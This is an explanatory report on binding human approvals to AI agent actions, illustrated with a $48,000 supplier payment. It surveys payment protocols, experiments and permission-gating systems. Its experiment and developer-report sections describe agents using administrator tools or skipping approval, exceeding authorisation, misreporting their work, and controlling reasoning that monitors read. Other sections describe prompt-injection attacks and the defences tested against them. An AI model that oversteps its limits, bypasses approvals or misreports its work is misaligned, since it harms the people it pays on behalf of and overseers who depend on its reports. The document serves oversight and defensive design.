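The researchers also audited ten agent runtimes, the software that runs an agent's tool calls and pauses for approval. Of the eight approval mechanisms whose effect binding they could measure, three passed, one passed partly, and four allowed the action to be changed after approval. None of the seven runtimes they could test for flooding limited how many approvals an agent could request in one run. Developers can add these protections, but the runtime's built-in pause often lacks them.

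Kodathala and colleagues proved ASU's binding and single-use properties with Tamarin, a tool for verifying security protocols. The proof that a person approved the exact action rests on three assumptions about how people use the system:

- The person decides from the card and ignores the agent's explanation. In a simulation with an approver who believed whatever the agent wrote, attacks succeeded 54% of the time, with or without the trusted card. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%.
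- The agent cannot register a passkey in the person's name. If the manager has never set one up, an agent could enrol its own and approve its own requests. ASU therefore requires a one-time link, delivered outside the agent's reach, for the first passkey.
- The page that asks for the passkey is honest. A phone signs the message without displaying it, so a dishonest page could show one payment and obtain a signature for another.

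Because of the last assumption, a passkey needs something like NIST's trusted path. A passkey alone doesn't prove that the person saw the payment.

Using a separate phone made almost no difference in the experiments. A trusted card on the agent's own computer gave the same result as the phone in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed for an unrelated reason. But the attacker in these experiments could never control the computer's display, and such control is the main danger a phone protects against. A company whose agent can operate the manager's laptop has good reason to put the approval on another device.

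### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Payment companies have turned similar ideas into products and open protocols. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, records a user's authorization in a signed document called a mandate. AP2's *Agent Authorization* divides the process into two steps.

In mandate delegation, the agent writes the terms for the user to authorize. A trusted surface, such as a part of the app the model does not control, shows them to the user. If the user agrees, the software signs the mandate and gives it to the agent to keep.

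In action authorization, a merchant or another verifier asks the agent for proof that it may act. The agent presents the mandate, and the verifier checks the signatures and terms. The check fails if the verifier does not recognise a term. The verifier then returns a signed receipt recording success or an error.

The signing key can belong to the user's digital credential, and the verifier then trusts the organisation that issued the credential to ensure proper consent. Alternatively, the agent's provider can hold the key, which is simpler to set up but requires verifiers to trust each provider separately. AP2 requires the provider to ensure that the agent can neither read the key nor use it without the trusted surface. If that separation fails, the agent can sign mandates itself.

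In AP2, a closed mandate covers one particular transaction, and the user can sign it directly. An open mandate sets limits on transactions that the agent may choose later. The user signs those limits, and the agent then uses its own key to sign a closed mandate that fits them. In one of AP2's examples, an open mandate permits the purchase of a particular pair of gold sneakers in women's size 9 from one merchant and expires after an hour.

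In AP2's example of a request to a user's digital credential, the agent supplies one object with the text for the confirmation screen and another with the mandate to sign. The trusted surface has to make sure that the two match, because otherwise the user could read "$150" while signing for another amount.

Kodathala and colleagues attacked AP2's reference software, which rejected every attempt to change what the user had signed. However, two merchants can look the same on its sample confirmation card, because the card displays a name that the merchant chooses, while the signature covers the merchant's identifier. The software also enforces a total budget only if the developer keeps a record of earlier spending. Without one, two payments that are each within the budget can both succeed even if together they exceed it.

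*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) argues that a valid signature does not guarantee that a transaction reflects what the user wanted. It adds that AP2 relies on separate protocols for messages between agents and for tool calls, so flaws in either can affect payments. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) checks whether AP2 and three other protocols keep the necessary facts consistent throughout a transaction, and finds problems across them. Checking each message by itself is therefore not enough, as with the approvals for versions 7 and 8.

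### Stripe's approval of each purchase

Link, a consumer wallet from the payment company Stripe, asks the user to approve every purchase an agent makes and hides the user's real card or bank number from the agent. According to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, the agent creates a spend request with an amount, the seller and a description of the purchase. The user has 30 minutes to approve it. Link then gives the agent a single-use payment credential, such as a temporary card number. If tax or shipping raises the price above the approved amount, the user has to approve the new total.

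Link requires a passkey, face or fingerprint check for each approval and does not accept a password. This does fairly well on the working test for withholding the power to approve, provided the agent cannot operate the device that performs the check.

According to Link's help page, the customer's approval is "only an approval of the proposed spend amount", and users are responsible even if the agent accidentally buys a different product. The agent writes the description that the customer reads, which must be at least 100 characters long. For temporary card numbers, the agent also supplies the seller's name, while for Stripe's other credentials Link identifies the seller itself. The customer therefore reliably controls the amount but depends on the agent to describe what the money will buy, like the approvers who read only the agent's account of an email.

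Where the approval appears can also matter. Meta's personal agent, Muse, uses the Link wallet, and Stripe says that Muse users approve the transaction total in the chat. If the phone's operating system runs the biometric check, the agent still cannot complete it. But the agent also writes in the chat, so the app should build the approval panel from Link's own data and make it clearly distinct from the agent's messages.

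Stripe's *Treasury for agents* is closer to the case of the company's $48,000 payment. It has separate tools for setting up a recipient and for sending money, each with its own permission. By default, a person must review and approve any action that moves real money, but this may not cover setting up a recipient, which moves no money. A company should withhold the recipient tool from an agent that prepares payments, or have someone verify every new recipient. Otherwise, the agent could add a fraudster's account and the manager could later approve a payment to it.

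*Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that businesses can decide when a payment needs human approval. One early customer, a children's education platform whose founder is its only employee, plans to let an agent pay contractors but require a human to approve every payment.

Stripe is also moving towards approval in advance for consumers. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* describes a choice between approving each purchase amount and approving a budget for the agent to spend. Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026) reported in October that the budget option was still a future feature. BTC-ECHO's *Stripe setzt beim Bezahlen mit KI-Agenten auf Stablecoins* describes a separate arrangement in which selected US users can deposit money for an AI shopping service to spend.

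### Who decides under a mandate signed in advance

Under the working test, an open mandate gives the agent some power to approve, because the agent can choose any purchase within the limits the user set and produce a valid approval for it by itself.

Open mandates vary widely in how much they leave to the agent. With the sneaker mandate, the agent chooses little more than when to buy within the hour. A mandate to pay any approved supplier up to $50,000 per invoice for a month leaves the agent to decide which invoices are genuine, which is most of what the finance manager's approval was for. It also doesn't limit the total loss. A cap of $200,000 for the month would limit it, if the verifier adds up the payments itself. AP2 has the agent reduce an open mandate's scope after each receipt, which a compromised agent might not do.

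Supporters of advance mandates can reply that people delegate this way all the time. A standing order for electricity is still the customer's decision, and one careful choice of limits may be better than 60 hurried approvals a day. NIST's suggestion of a "flight plan" rests on the same reasoning. The argument is convincing for small, repetitive purchases with few possible payees, where the customer can foresee nearly everything the agent might do.

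The safety of approving similar requests in advance depends largely on how carefully the person sets the limits. ASU lets users do this by ticking a box, and Kodathala and colleagues tested the feature against attempts to redirect a message to a new recipient. With a simulated approver who read the important fields but sometimes missed a changed address, the feature reduced successful attacks from 20% to 0%, because the permission covered only a fixed recipient. With a careless approver, the feature raised them from 30% to 70%, because one careless tick also approved later requests. The researchers chose the approvers' error rates, so the direction of each change is more informative than the percentages.

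When a person signs a mandate in advance, they set the limits and the agent makes part of the decision within them. A company can reasonably use such a mandate to buy printer paper. For a $48,000 transfer that it may never recover, the manager should sign a closed mandate that specifies the exact payee, account and amount.

### The $48,000 payment from draft to release

Under the dual-authorization rule set out earlier, payments above $25,000 need both the finance manager and the controller. The company could handle this one as follows:

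1. The agent submits a draft with the supplier, bank account, amount, currency, invoice number and payment date. The payment system saves it as version 7 and computes its digest.
2. The system compares the account number with the verified supplier record, which the agent cannot edit. If they match, it sends a card built from the saved draft to each approver's phone. The agent's notes do not appear on the card.
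3. The manager and the controller each confirm with a passkey. Both signatures cover the digest and the reference number of the request. The approvals expire at five o'clock, an hour after the day's transfers leave.
4. At four, the system checks that both approvals still stand and name version 7, that the supplier record is unchanged, and that the delivery record is in place. In the same step it marks the approvals as used and commits the saved order for release to the bank.
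5. If the connection fails and the agent tries again, the system returns the original result instead of making a second payment. Biometric Update's article on access requests recommends the same treatment for repeated requests.

Commit-time authorization alone does not limit an approval to one use, so the company's policy must state that each payment uses up its approvals. The table shows how the system would respond if something went wrong.

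| What goes wrong | Condition that fails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes the account number after approval | Bound | The system refuses the payment |
| Someone edits the supplier's bank details before four o'clock | Current | The system refuses and requests new approvals |
| The manager withdraws approval at three | Live | The system refuses the payment |
| The manager approves version 7 and the controller approves version 8 | Coherent | The system waits until both approve the same version |
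| The agent submits the approved payment twice | The single-use rule | The company pays once |
| The supplier record already contains a fraudster's account | None | The payment goes out |

The fraudster's account passes every check because the draft matches the record and both approvers sign exactly what they see. To prevent this loss, someone has to verify the account before it enters the supplier record, for example by calling the supplier on a number that did not come from the invoice.

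## Experiments on models that hold more authority than their task needs

If a company could trust its purchasing agent to obey an instruction to approve payments only with the finance manager's consent, it would hardly need separate permissions or approval gates. In 2026, several research groups tested how models behave in roughly this position. Some gave an agent more power than its task needed and recorded whether it used the excess, while others also told the agent its limits.

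### When a weaker tool would do

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 simulated scenarios in fields ranging from healthcare to databases. Each gave an agent one task and six tools, three with ordinary access and three with more than the task needed, such as administrator rights or a way to skip an approval process. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task on its own, so the agent never needed the extra access.

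The first call to each weaker tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but the second succeeded. The stronger tools always worked. The researchers gave the agent up to five turns and counted the scenario as over-privileged if it used a stronger tool without first trying every weaker one.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The overall rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. The table shows the two kinds of excess that matter most for approvals.

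| Model | Used administrator powers it did not need | Bypassed validation or approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| GLM-5 | 12.9% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 5.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.3% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 37.4% | 29.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.4% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 49.6% | 49.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 72.7% | 74.1% |
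| Qwen3-8B | 83.5% | 87.1% |

Many agents turned to a stronger tool only after something had gone wrong. GPT-5.2 used one first in 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In one scenario, a small Qwen model had to enrol a student in a biology course. The enrolment tool returned a temporary error with an instruction to retry, but the agent instead used an administrator's tool that overrode the enrolment rules. A purchasing agent with an emergency override might similarly use it when the approval service is down for a minute.

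The scoring is strict, since an agent that has seen two tools fail might reasonably expect the third to fail too. The basic test also didn't forbid the stronger tools, so it shows which tools an agent prefers to use, but not whether it would use the stronger ones against orders.

### Security instructions and further training

Yang and colleagues next told three small Qwen3 models to prefer tools with minimal privileges, to avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and to retry at the same privilege level before going higher. This made the models choose over-privileged tools less often, but the effect weakened once the lower-privilege tools began to fail, which is when the instruction mattered most.

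General safety training didn't reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. The researchers tried AgentAlign, an existing method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut one Qwen2.5 model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. In a Ministral model, the harm score fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but over-privileged use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Refusing harmful requests seems to be largely separate from choosing the narrower of two permitted tools.

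Training models to try weaker tools before escalating worked better. The researchers showed each model worked examples and then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for each attempt. A model earned 1 point for finishing with only the weaker tools and 0.3 for escalating after trying all of them, and lost 1 for escalating sooner. The over-privileged rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0% for Qwen3-8B, while the models kept at least 95.8% of their earlier scores on general tests. But the training scenarios used the same pattern as the test, with one failure followed by success, so the models may partly have learned to retry in that particular simulation. Even after this training, Qwen3-8B did worse than several larger models that hadn't received it.

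### Unstated and stated limits

A user's request also implies limits it doesn't state. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, wrote 286 tasks based on 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but has not authorised it to post there. Four recent models exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high reasoning effort (19.1%).

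In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary job pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%). Blocking every prompt injection would therefore leave much of the problem in place. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. The agents chose when to ask, so this doesn't prove that asking reduced overstepping.

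*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reported higher rates. The most capable of the 13 models tested overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, even though 86% of the tasks had at least one run that succeeded within bounds. However, the researchers normally kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs had overstepped, so these rates describe deliberately tempting situations rather than everyday work. Models that completed more tasks also tended to overstep more, but Zhang and colleagues found no such correlation, so it is unclear whether greater capability makes overstepping more likely.

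Telling an agent what the user has authorised can make it much less likely to exceed that authority. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code on harmless requests. The agent went beyond what the user had authorised in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated the authorisation, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement.

Agents follow stated limits less reliably when the limits prevent them from finishing a task. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave security agents goals that they could reach only by crossing a stated limit, and estimated that they crossed it in 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. An agent told to wait for a manager's approval may therefore do so on most days, but pay a supplier without it when the manager is away and the supplier wants payment by five o'clock.

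### Three models told to require approval

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Qishuai Jing, an independent researcher, tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with the same instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 proposed actions five times. Some were ordinary work, some were openly dangerous, and others were attempts to get round the rules.

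Jing obtained 447 usable answers about the openly dangerous operations and scored 349 of them (78.1%) as permitting the operation. Jing counted a request for approval as permission, reasoning that an agent working alone might grant its own request. But if a manager answers the requests, a model that asks for approval has done what the instruction required. The 78.1% therefore measures how often the models did not refuse outright, and overstates how often they ignored the instruction.

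Jing scored GPT-6 Astra as permitting every dangerous operation, and reports that it treated a bare "please execute this" as authorisation. Yet it asked for approval in 32.7% of its answers, or about 245 of 750. Only 150 of the 750 answers concerned openly dangerous operations, so readers can't tell from the published totals how many of those operations it would have run without asking.

The finding that the models are inconsistent depends less on that scoring choice. Even at the setting that minimises randomness, a model's five answers all agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. A company that tried such an instruction once and saw the agent ask for approval could not count on it doing so the next time.

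### How much the gate and the sandbox stopped

Jing also built a system in which the model does not decide whether an action is allowed. A planner drafts the action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person, using fixed rules rather than a language model. An executor runs approved actions, and an auditor later reviews the log. Jing tested eight versions of the system on the full benchmark of 313 cases, which had supplied the 150 cases used to test the models. The full benchmark includes 117 working attacks that tried to get a forbidden action past the rules.

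| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded, out of 117 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, with no gate | 115 | 98.3% |
| A simple gate that checks the text of commands | 51 | 43.6% |
| The full design without a sandbox | 36 | 30.8% |
| The deployed system, with an operating-system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

The sandbox restricts what a program can change on the computer, regardless of how the command is written. It stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that had got past everything else, about a quarter of the total fall in successful attacks. That share depends partly on the order in which Jing added the protections, because the sandbox alone might have stopped many of the attacks that the gate caught. Without the sandbox, the policy gate and the rest of the design would have let through almost a third of the attacks.

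The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves, so Jing ran 94 of the attacks on a copy of the real system. Of the 66 that gave a usable test, five (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is partly luck, because the model also predicted five successes, but those five attacks all failed. Jing classed one of the five that had an effect as a genuine escape from the sandbox. A further test tried 88 commands with the sandbox on and off, and 45 ran only when it was off.

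The headline rate also leaves out the openly dangerous operations. The deployed system's false-allow rate for these was 23.0%, which again counts requests for approval as permission. On ordinary work, it wrongly refused 6 of 54 tasks, a false-denial rate of 11.1%. In all six, the gate allowed the task but the sandbox blocked it, because the two had different lists of places where the agent could write. Jing first calculated a rate of 20.4%, then found that five of the refusals included in that figure came from an error in the model of the sandbox.

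The benchmark uncovered four faults that design review had missed. One version let an agent change a file after approval, and another let it use the same approval twice. The system blocked 90.3% of altered or misused approvals, up from 61.3%, after effect binding was added by having the executor check the file again just before running it. Before Jing fixed the log, it also lost up to 31% of its records when eight programs wrote to it at once. An auditor who relied on the earlier log could have concluded that nobody had approved an action when someone had.

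The 78.1% for the instruction and the 7.7% for the system are not directly comparable, because they measure different kinds of operation on different samples. The instructed models permitted 90% to 100% of 59 attempts to get round the rules, while the system permitted 9 of 117. They did better than the system on ordinary tasks, blocking at most 1 of 30. One person designed the system, wrote the attacks and scored the results, and tested a single implementation on one Windows computer. The direction of the result is plausible, but another company's gate could do much better or worse.

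Hossen (2026) found in *The Agent Clicks Approve* that browser agents can be led to approve access not specified in their task.

### What developers report about current models

Developers see similar behaviour in their own tests. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story from 28 September, reports that the model had problems with "scope authorization". It went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and at times gave false accounts of what it had or had not done.

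According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", where a model gives up when it hits an obstacle. The temporary errors in the tool experiments were such obstacles. Training a model to persist could make it more useful but also more likely to look for a way around an approval.

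GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September, did better in the company's own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes it as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* adds that it never tried to circumvent an automatic review of its actions, compared with 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

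The UK's AI Security Institute got a very different result with the same model. In its simulated cybersecurity tests, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs it continued after the testers told it that anything not listed was out of scope. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the model may have suspected that it was in a simulation. Still, a company that read only one set of results could misjudge whether the newer model was safer.

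OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which it released in November, were similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). If a manager relies on an agent's account of an invoice, such an omission could hide a fact that should have stopped the payment.

Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 behaved better than other developers' models but still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, was the company's most robust model yet on an outside test of prompt injection. But Anthropic found that it was somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. If an agent with this weakness had approval rights, a fraudster could exploit it by writing that the manager has already agreed.

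### Whether better-aligned models make strict limits unnecessary

Improvements in models may justify relaxing the limits. The best models in the tool experiments rarely took excess power, Claude Code stayed within limits when it knew them, and in the tests of revoked approvals some recent models almost always stopped when they received a notice to stop. Strict limits also have drawbacks, including the false denials in Jing's system and the time people spend on approvals. If a new model makes a tenth as many mistakes as the old one, a company could reasonably let it do more reversible work without asking.

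The case for relying on a model's good behaviour is weaker for binding approvals, because models have not improved steadily at staying within scope. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor but worse at this. OpenAI caught the problem before release, but a company that relies on good behaviour depends on every future update passing equally good tests. If the company withholds the right to make binding approvals, that limit stays in place when the vendor changes the model.

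Better behaviour can also lead people to take more risk. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises Anthropic's argument that Claude Mythos Preview was both its best-aligned model and the one posing the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it goes wrong, and people have an incentive to supervise it less. If a company responds to a safer model by giving it access to the payment system, the supplier database and the manager's mailbox, the total risk may rise even as the error rate falls.

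In an update to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI cautioned that seeing no failures in tests does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read. A company can check directly whether the payment system refuses an approval from the agent's account, which is much easier than establishing how the agent would behave in every situation where it might try to give one.

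### A low error rate over many payments

Even a very reliable agent will probably make a mistake if it acts often enough. If the chance of a wrong approval is *p* for each payment, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval in *n* payments is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A company that makes 60 payments each working day, 250 days a year, makes 15,000 a year.

| Chance of a wrong approval per payment | Average number in a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
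|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 15 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015 | 1.5% |

These rates are illustrations. The benchmark results above would be the wrong numbers to use, because researchers chose those tasks to tempt the agents.

The same formula applies to attacks. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect prompt injections in its internal test, up from 96.23%. This raises the number of independent attempts of similar difficulty an attacker would need for an even chance of success from about 18 to about 330. The improvement is large, but sending 330 invoices would still cost a criminal little compared with the $48,000 they hope to collect.

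Testing can rarely show that an agent is reliable enough. Suppose an agent made no mistakes in 54,000 realistic trials, about the number of tasks in OpenAI's simulation. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 in 18,000. At that rate, the agent would be more likely than not to make a wrong approval within the year. To show that the yearly chance of a wrong approval was below 1%, the company would need about 4.5 million trials without a mistake.

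Whether this matters depends on how much harm a mistake does. If most payments are small and the bank can usually recall them, one or two errors a year may cost less than having a manager review all 15,000. The average is much less reassuring if a single error could empty the company's account or delete its only copy of a database, because years of good decisions would not restore the money or the data. Mistakes may also come in batches, since an agent that accepts a forged invoice once can accept it again the same afternoon. At the same average rate, batches make a year without errors more likely and a bad year worse.

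Requiring a manager's approval reduces the risk only to the extent that the manager catches the agent's mistakes. If one in every 1,000 payments the agent prepares is wrong, and the manager stops nine out of ten of those, one payment in 10,000 still goes out wrong.

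## Tests of systems that narrow an agent's permissions

Researchers have built systems that limit an agent's permissions to what its current task needs, often changing them several times as the agent works. In published tests, these systems stop most injected instructions. The tests provide much less evidence about whether an agent can bypass a human approval.

### Five places to set a limit

The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes five levels of least privilege, and the purchasing agent could have one setting at each level.

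| Level | Setting for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Visible tools | The agent sees tools for reading invoices and drafting payments, but none for approving them |
| Current step | The drafting tool appears only after the agent has matched the invoice to an order and a delivery record |
| Arguments | A draft must use the account number in the verified supplier record |
| Data | The agent receives one invoice and its order, without other suppliers' bank details |
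| Sub-agents | A sub-agent that checks deliveries can read delivery records and do nothing else |

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they limit which tools an agent sees but don't, by default, check whether each call is authorised. Many developers therefore lack that check unless they build it themselves.

Ordinary credentials make it difficult to restrict permissions at the argument level. OAuth, a standard that lets one program use a person's account at another service, grants permissions called scopes, such as the right to start transfers. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope covers a kind of operation, not the particular one a task requires. A token that permits the $48,000 transfer would therefore permit other transfers too. The paper proposes deriving a narrower, signed permission from the wording of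 the task, although that wording can be ambiguous, according to the survey.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that sets a limit on authority for the whole task before the agent reads any files. When the agent later delegates work, it requests a share of that authority for the sub-agent. Hostile text in a file may influence the request but cannot raise the limit.

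### Progent's rules for tools and arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a program between the agent and its tools. The program follows a policy, which is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool depending on the arguments. For example, a rule might allow messages to Alice only. Progent works as follows:

1. A language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes the first policy.
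2. When the agent requests a call, the program checks the rules for that tool, starting with those that forbid calls. The first rule that fits decides the matter. If none fits, the program blocks the call.
3. After each call, a model decides whether the policy may need changing. It doesn't see the call's result, which might contain an injected instruction. If a change may be needed, a model that does see the result proposes a new policy.
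4. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can hold together, compares the two policies. The new one takes effect automatically if it allows nothing that the old one blocked. Otherwise it needs approval.

If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*). A proposal that removes ten permissions and adds one therefore needs approval.

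Suppose the purchasing agent has permission to read one invoice, which refers to an order the agent also needs to see. The invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the supplier list to a stranger. Reading the order and sending the email would both require a wider policy. The solver can detect that, but it cannot determine which request is legitimate, so the approver has to decide.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while attackers inject text to redirect them. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

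In these main tests, Progent automatically approved every request to widen the policy, so the low attack rates depend only on GPT-4o writing good rules and the program enforcing them. The first policy, without later updates, reduced the attack rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Adding manual review reduced it to 0%, but the researchers assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness and would reject any malicious address.

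Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, so a long task with 20 updates would produce about one request on average.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent depends on correct policies and that hostile tool results might loosen them. The solver prevents loosening a policy without approval, but a careless approver could still allow it. Shi and colleagues also attacked the model that updates the policy, again with every request approved, and this raised the attack rate only slightly.

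Progent lets people add general rules that the model's task rules cannot override. A company could use one to stop its purchasing agent from ever calling the approval tool, and no later update could remove the ban. However, when Progent runs as a separate proxy, it cannot control tools built into the agent. The company should therefore also withhold the approval right in the payment system.

Progent does not address bad choices among permitted actions. The researchers left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. A supplier could similarly persuade a purchasing agent to choose an overpriced product without the agent making a forbidden call.

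### Hiding risky tools until the task needs them

An agent cannot call a tool that the surrounding software does not offer it. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, use this in a method called risk-aware causal gating. People describe each tool by the facts it needs, the facts it establishes, its risk, and the facts that count as authorisation to use it. Before each step, the method does the following:

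1. It searches for the lowest-scoring sequence of tools that leads from the current facts to the goal. The score is the number of steps plus λ times the total risk, where a low-risk tool counts 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4.
2. It takes the tools that come next in the sequence and hides any medium- or high-risk tool that lacks authorisation.
3. If no tool is left, it offers the lowest-risk tool that can supply the missing authorisation, such as a confirmation step. If no trusted tool can supply it, the method stops and asks for outside help.

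The operator chooses λ. Suppose an agent can reach its goal in one high-risk step or four low-risk ones. The high-risk route scores 1 + 4λ and the low-risk route scores 4. The method selects the route with the lower score, which is the low-risk one when λ is above 0.75.

The test, called RiskGate, has 182 simulated tasks and 100 tools. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looks useful but is not yet authorised. Iyer and Babu first used a scripted agent that obeyed every injected instruction if it could see the necessary tool.

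| Tools the agent could see | Injected calls that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100% | 100% |
| Ten tools that best matched the request's keywords | 100% | 100% |
| Every tool usable at that step | 75% | 100% |
| Only the tools needed next, ignoring risk | 25% | 100% |
| Risk-aware causal gating, λ = 0.5 | 0% | 89% |
| Risk-aware causal gating, λ = 2 | 0% | 100% |

At λ = 0.5, half the tasks that legitimately needed an authorised action failed. The penalty was too small to steer the search away from a risky shortcut, which the gate then blocked.

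Iyer and Babu replaced the script with seven commercial and open models. For every model, the rate of injected high-risk calls was 25% when the filter ignored risk and 0% with gating. The test's design explains why the results are uniform. 20 of the 80 tasks contained a risky shortcut, which accounts for the 25%, and no model can call a tool that the gate has removed. The experiment confirms that the gate works as designed, but does not measure how often it would prevent an attack in an ordinary office.

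The method's protection also depends on what it counts as authorisation. In RiskGate, the tool for deleting emails becomes available once the state includes "deletion_approved". The tool that reads an email can add that fact, so an agent could get permission to delete an email by opening it. The transfer tool is better protected because it requires a separate payment confirmation. When the researchers let injected text forge the authorising facts, the attack rate returned to 25%. A company using this method for payments should accept only a signature from the manager's own device as confirmation.

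Two people labelled the tools' risks and used the higher label when they disagreed. The method doesn't check the arguments passed to an authorised tool, so it wouldn't block a transfer to a fraudster's account if the transfer tool was authorised.

### Restricting flows between tools

Whether an action is safe can depend on what happened before it. Sending an email is usually harmless, but not if the agent has just read confidential records and a stranger's instructions. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system built to take this history into account. It uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy governs what programs may do.

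Each tool has five labels:

- whether it acts on something local, external or physical
- whether it reads, writes or executes
- how sensitive the action is
- whether its output is trusted
- whether its output is personal

Other agents and databases have trust labels, and databases also have a privacy label. As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of how information has moved between users, agents, tools and databases. Before each tool call, it checks the graph against its policies, starting with the most specific. The first match determines whether it allows the call, denies it or asks the user. If nothing matches, SEAgent allows the call, whereas Progent would block it.

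One policy denies any moderately or highly sensitive write after the agent has received untrusted information from an external tool. Under this policy, an agent that had read a forged invoice could not change a supplier's bank details.

It could also stop the purchasing agent from doing its job. Every supplier invoice comes from outside, and drafting a payment is arguably a sensitive write. The company would have to label invoices as trusted, label drafting as low-sensitivity, or change the policy to ask a person. The first option would remove much of the protection against forged invoices. The second is reasonable if a person must still approve every draft.

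The researchers wrote the policies themselves and had a model propose the labels, which people then checked. No attack succeeded on either of two injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. On AgentDojo, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. The researchers measured performance on legitimate work separately, using the API-Bank benchmark.

| Tools needed for the task | Correct calls, unprotected | Correct calls, SEAgent | Tasks wrongly flagged as attacks |
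|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.33% | 74.73% | 0% |
| Two | 79.27% | 71.34% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.43% | 67.91% | 5.13% |

The attacks and the legitimate tasks came from different benchmarks, so the results don't show how many of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks the policies would have blocked. This gap could matter a lot, because many useful tasks involve acting on outside information.

The 5.13% represents two tasks in which the agent consulted Wikipedia and was then refused when it tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest that a real deployment could avoid these refusals by labelling Wikipedia as trusted. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would also give attackers a way to influence the agent.

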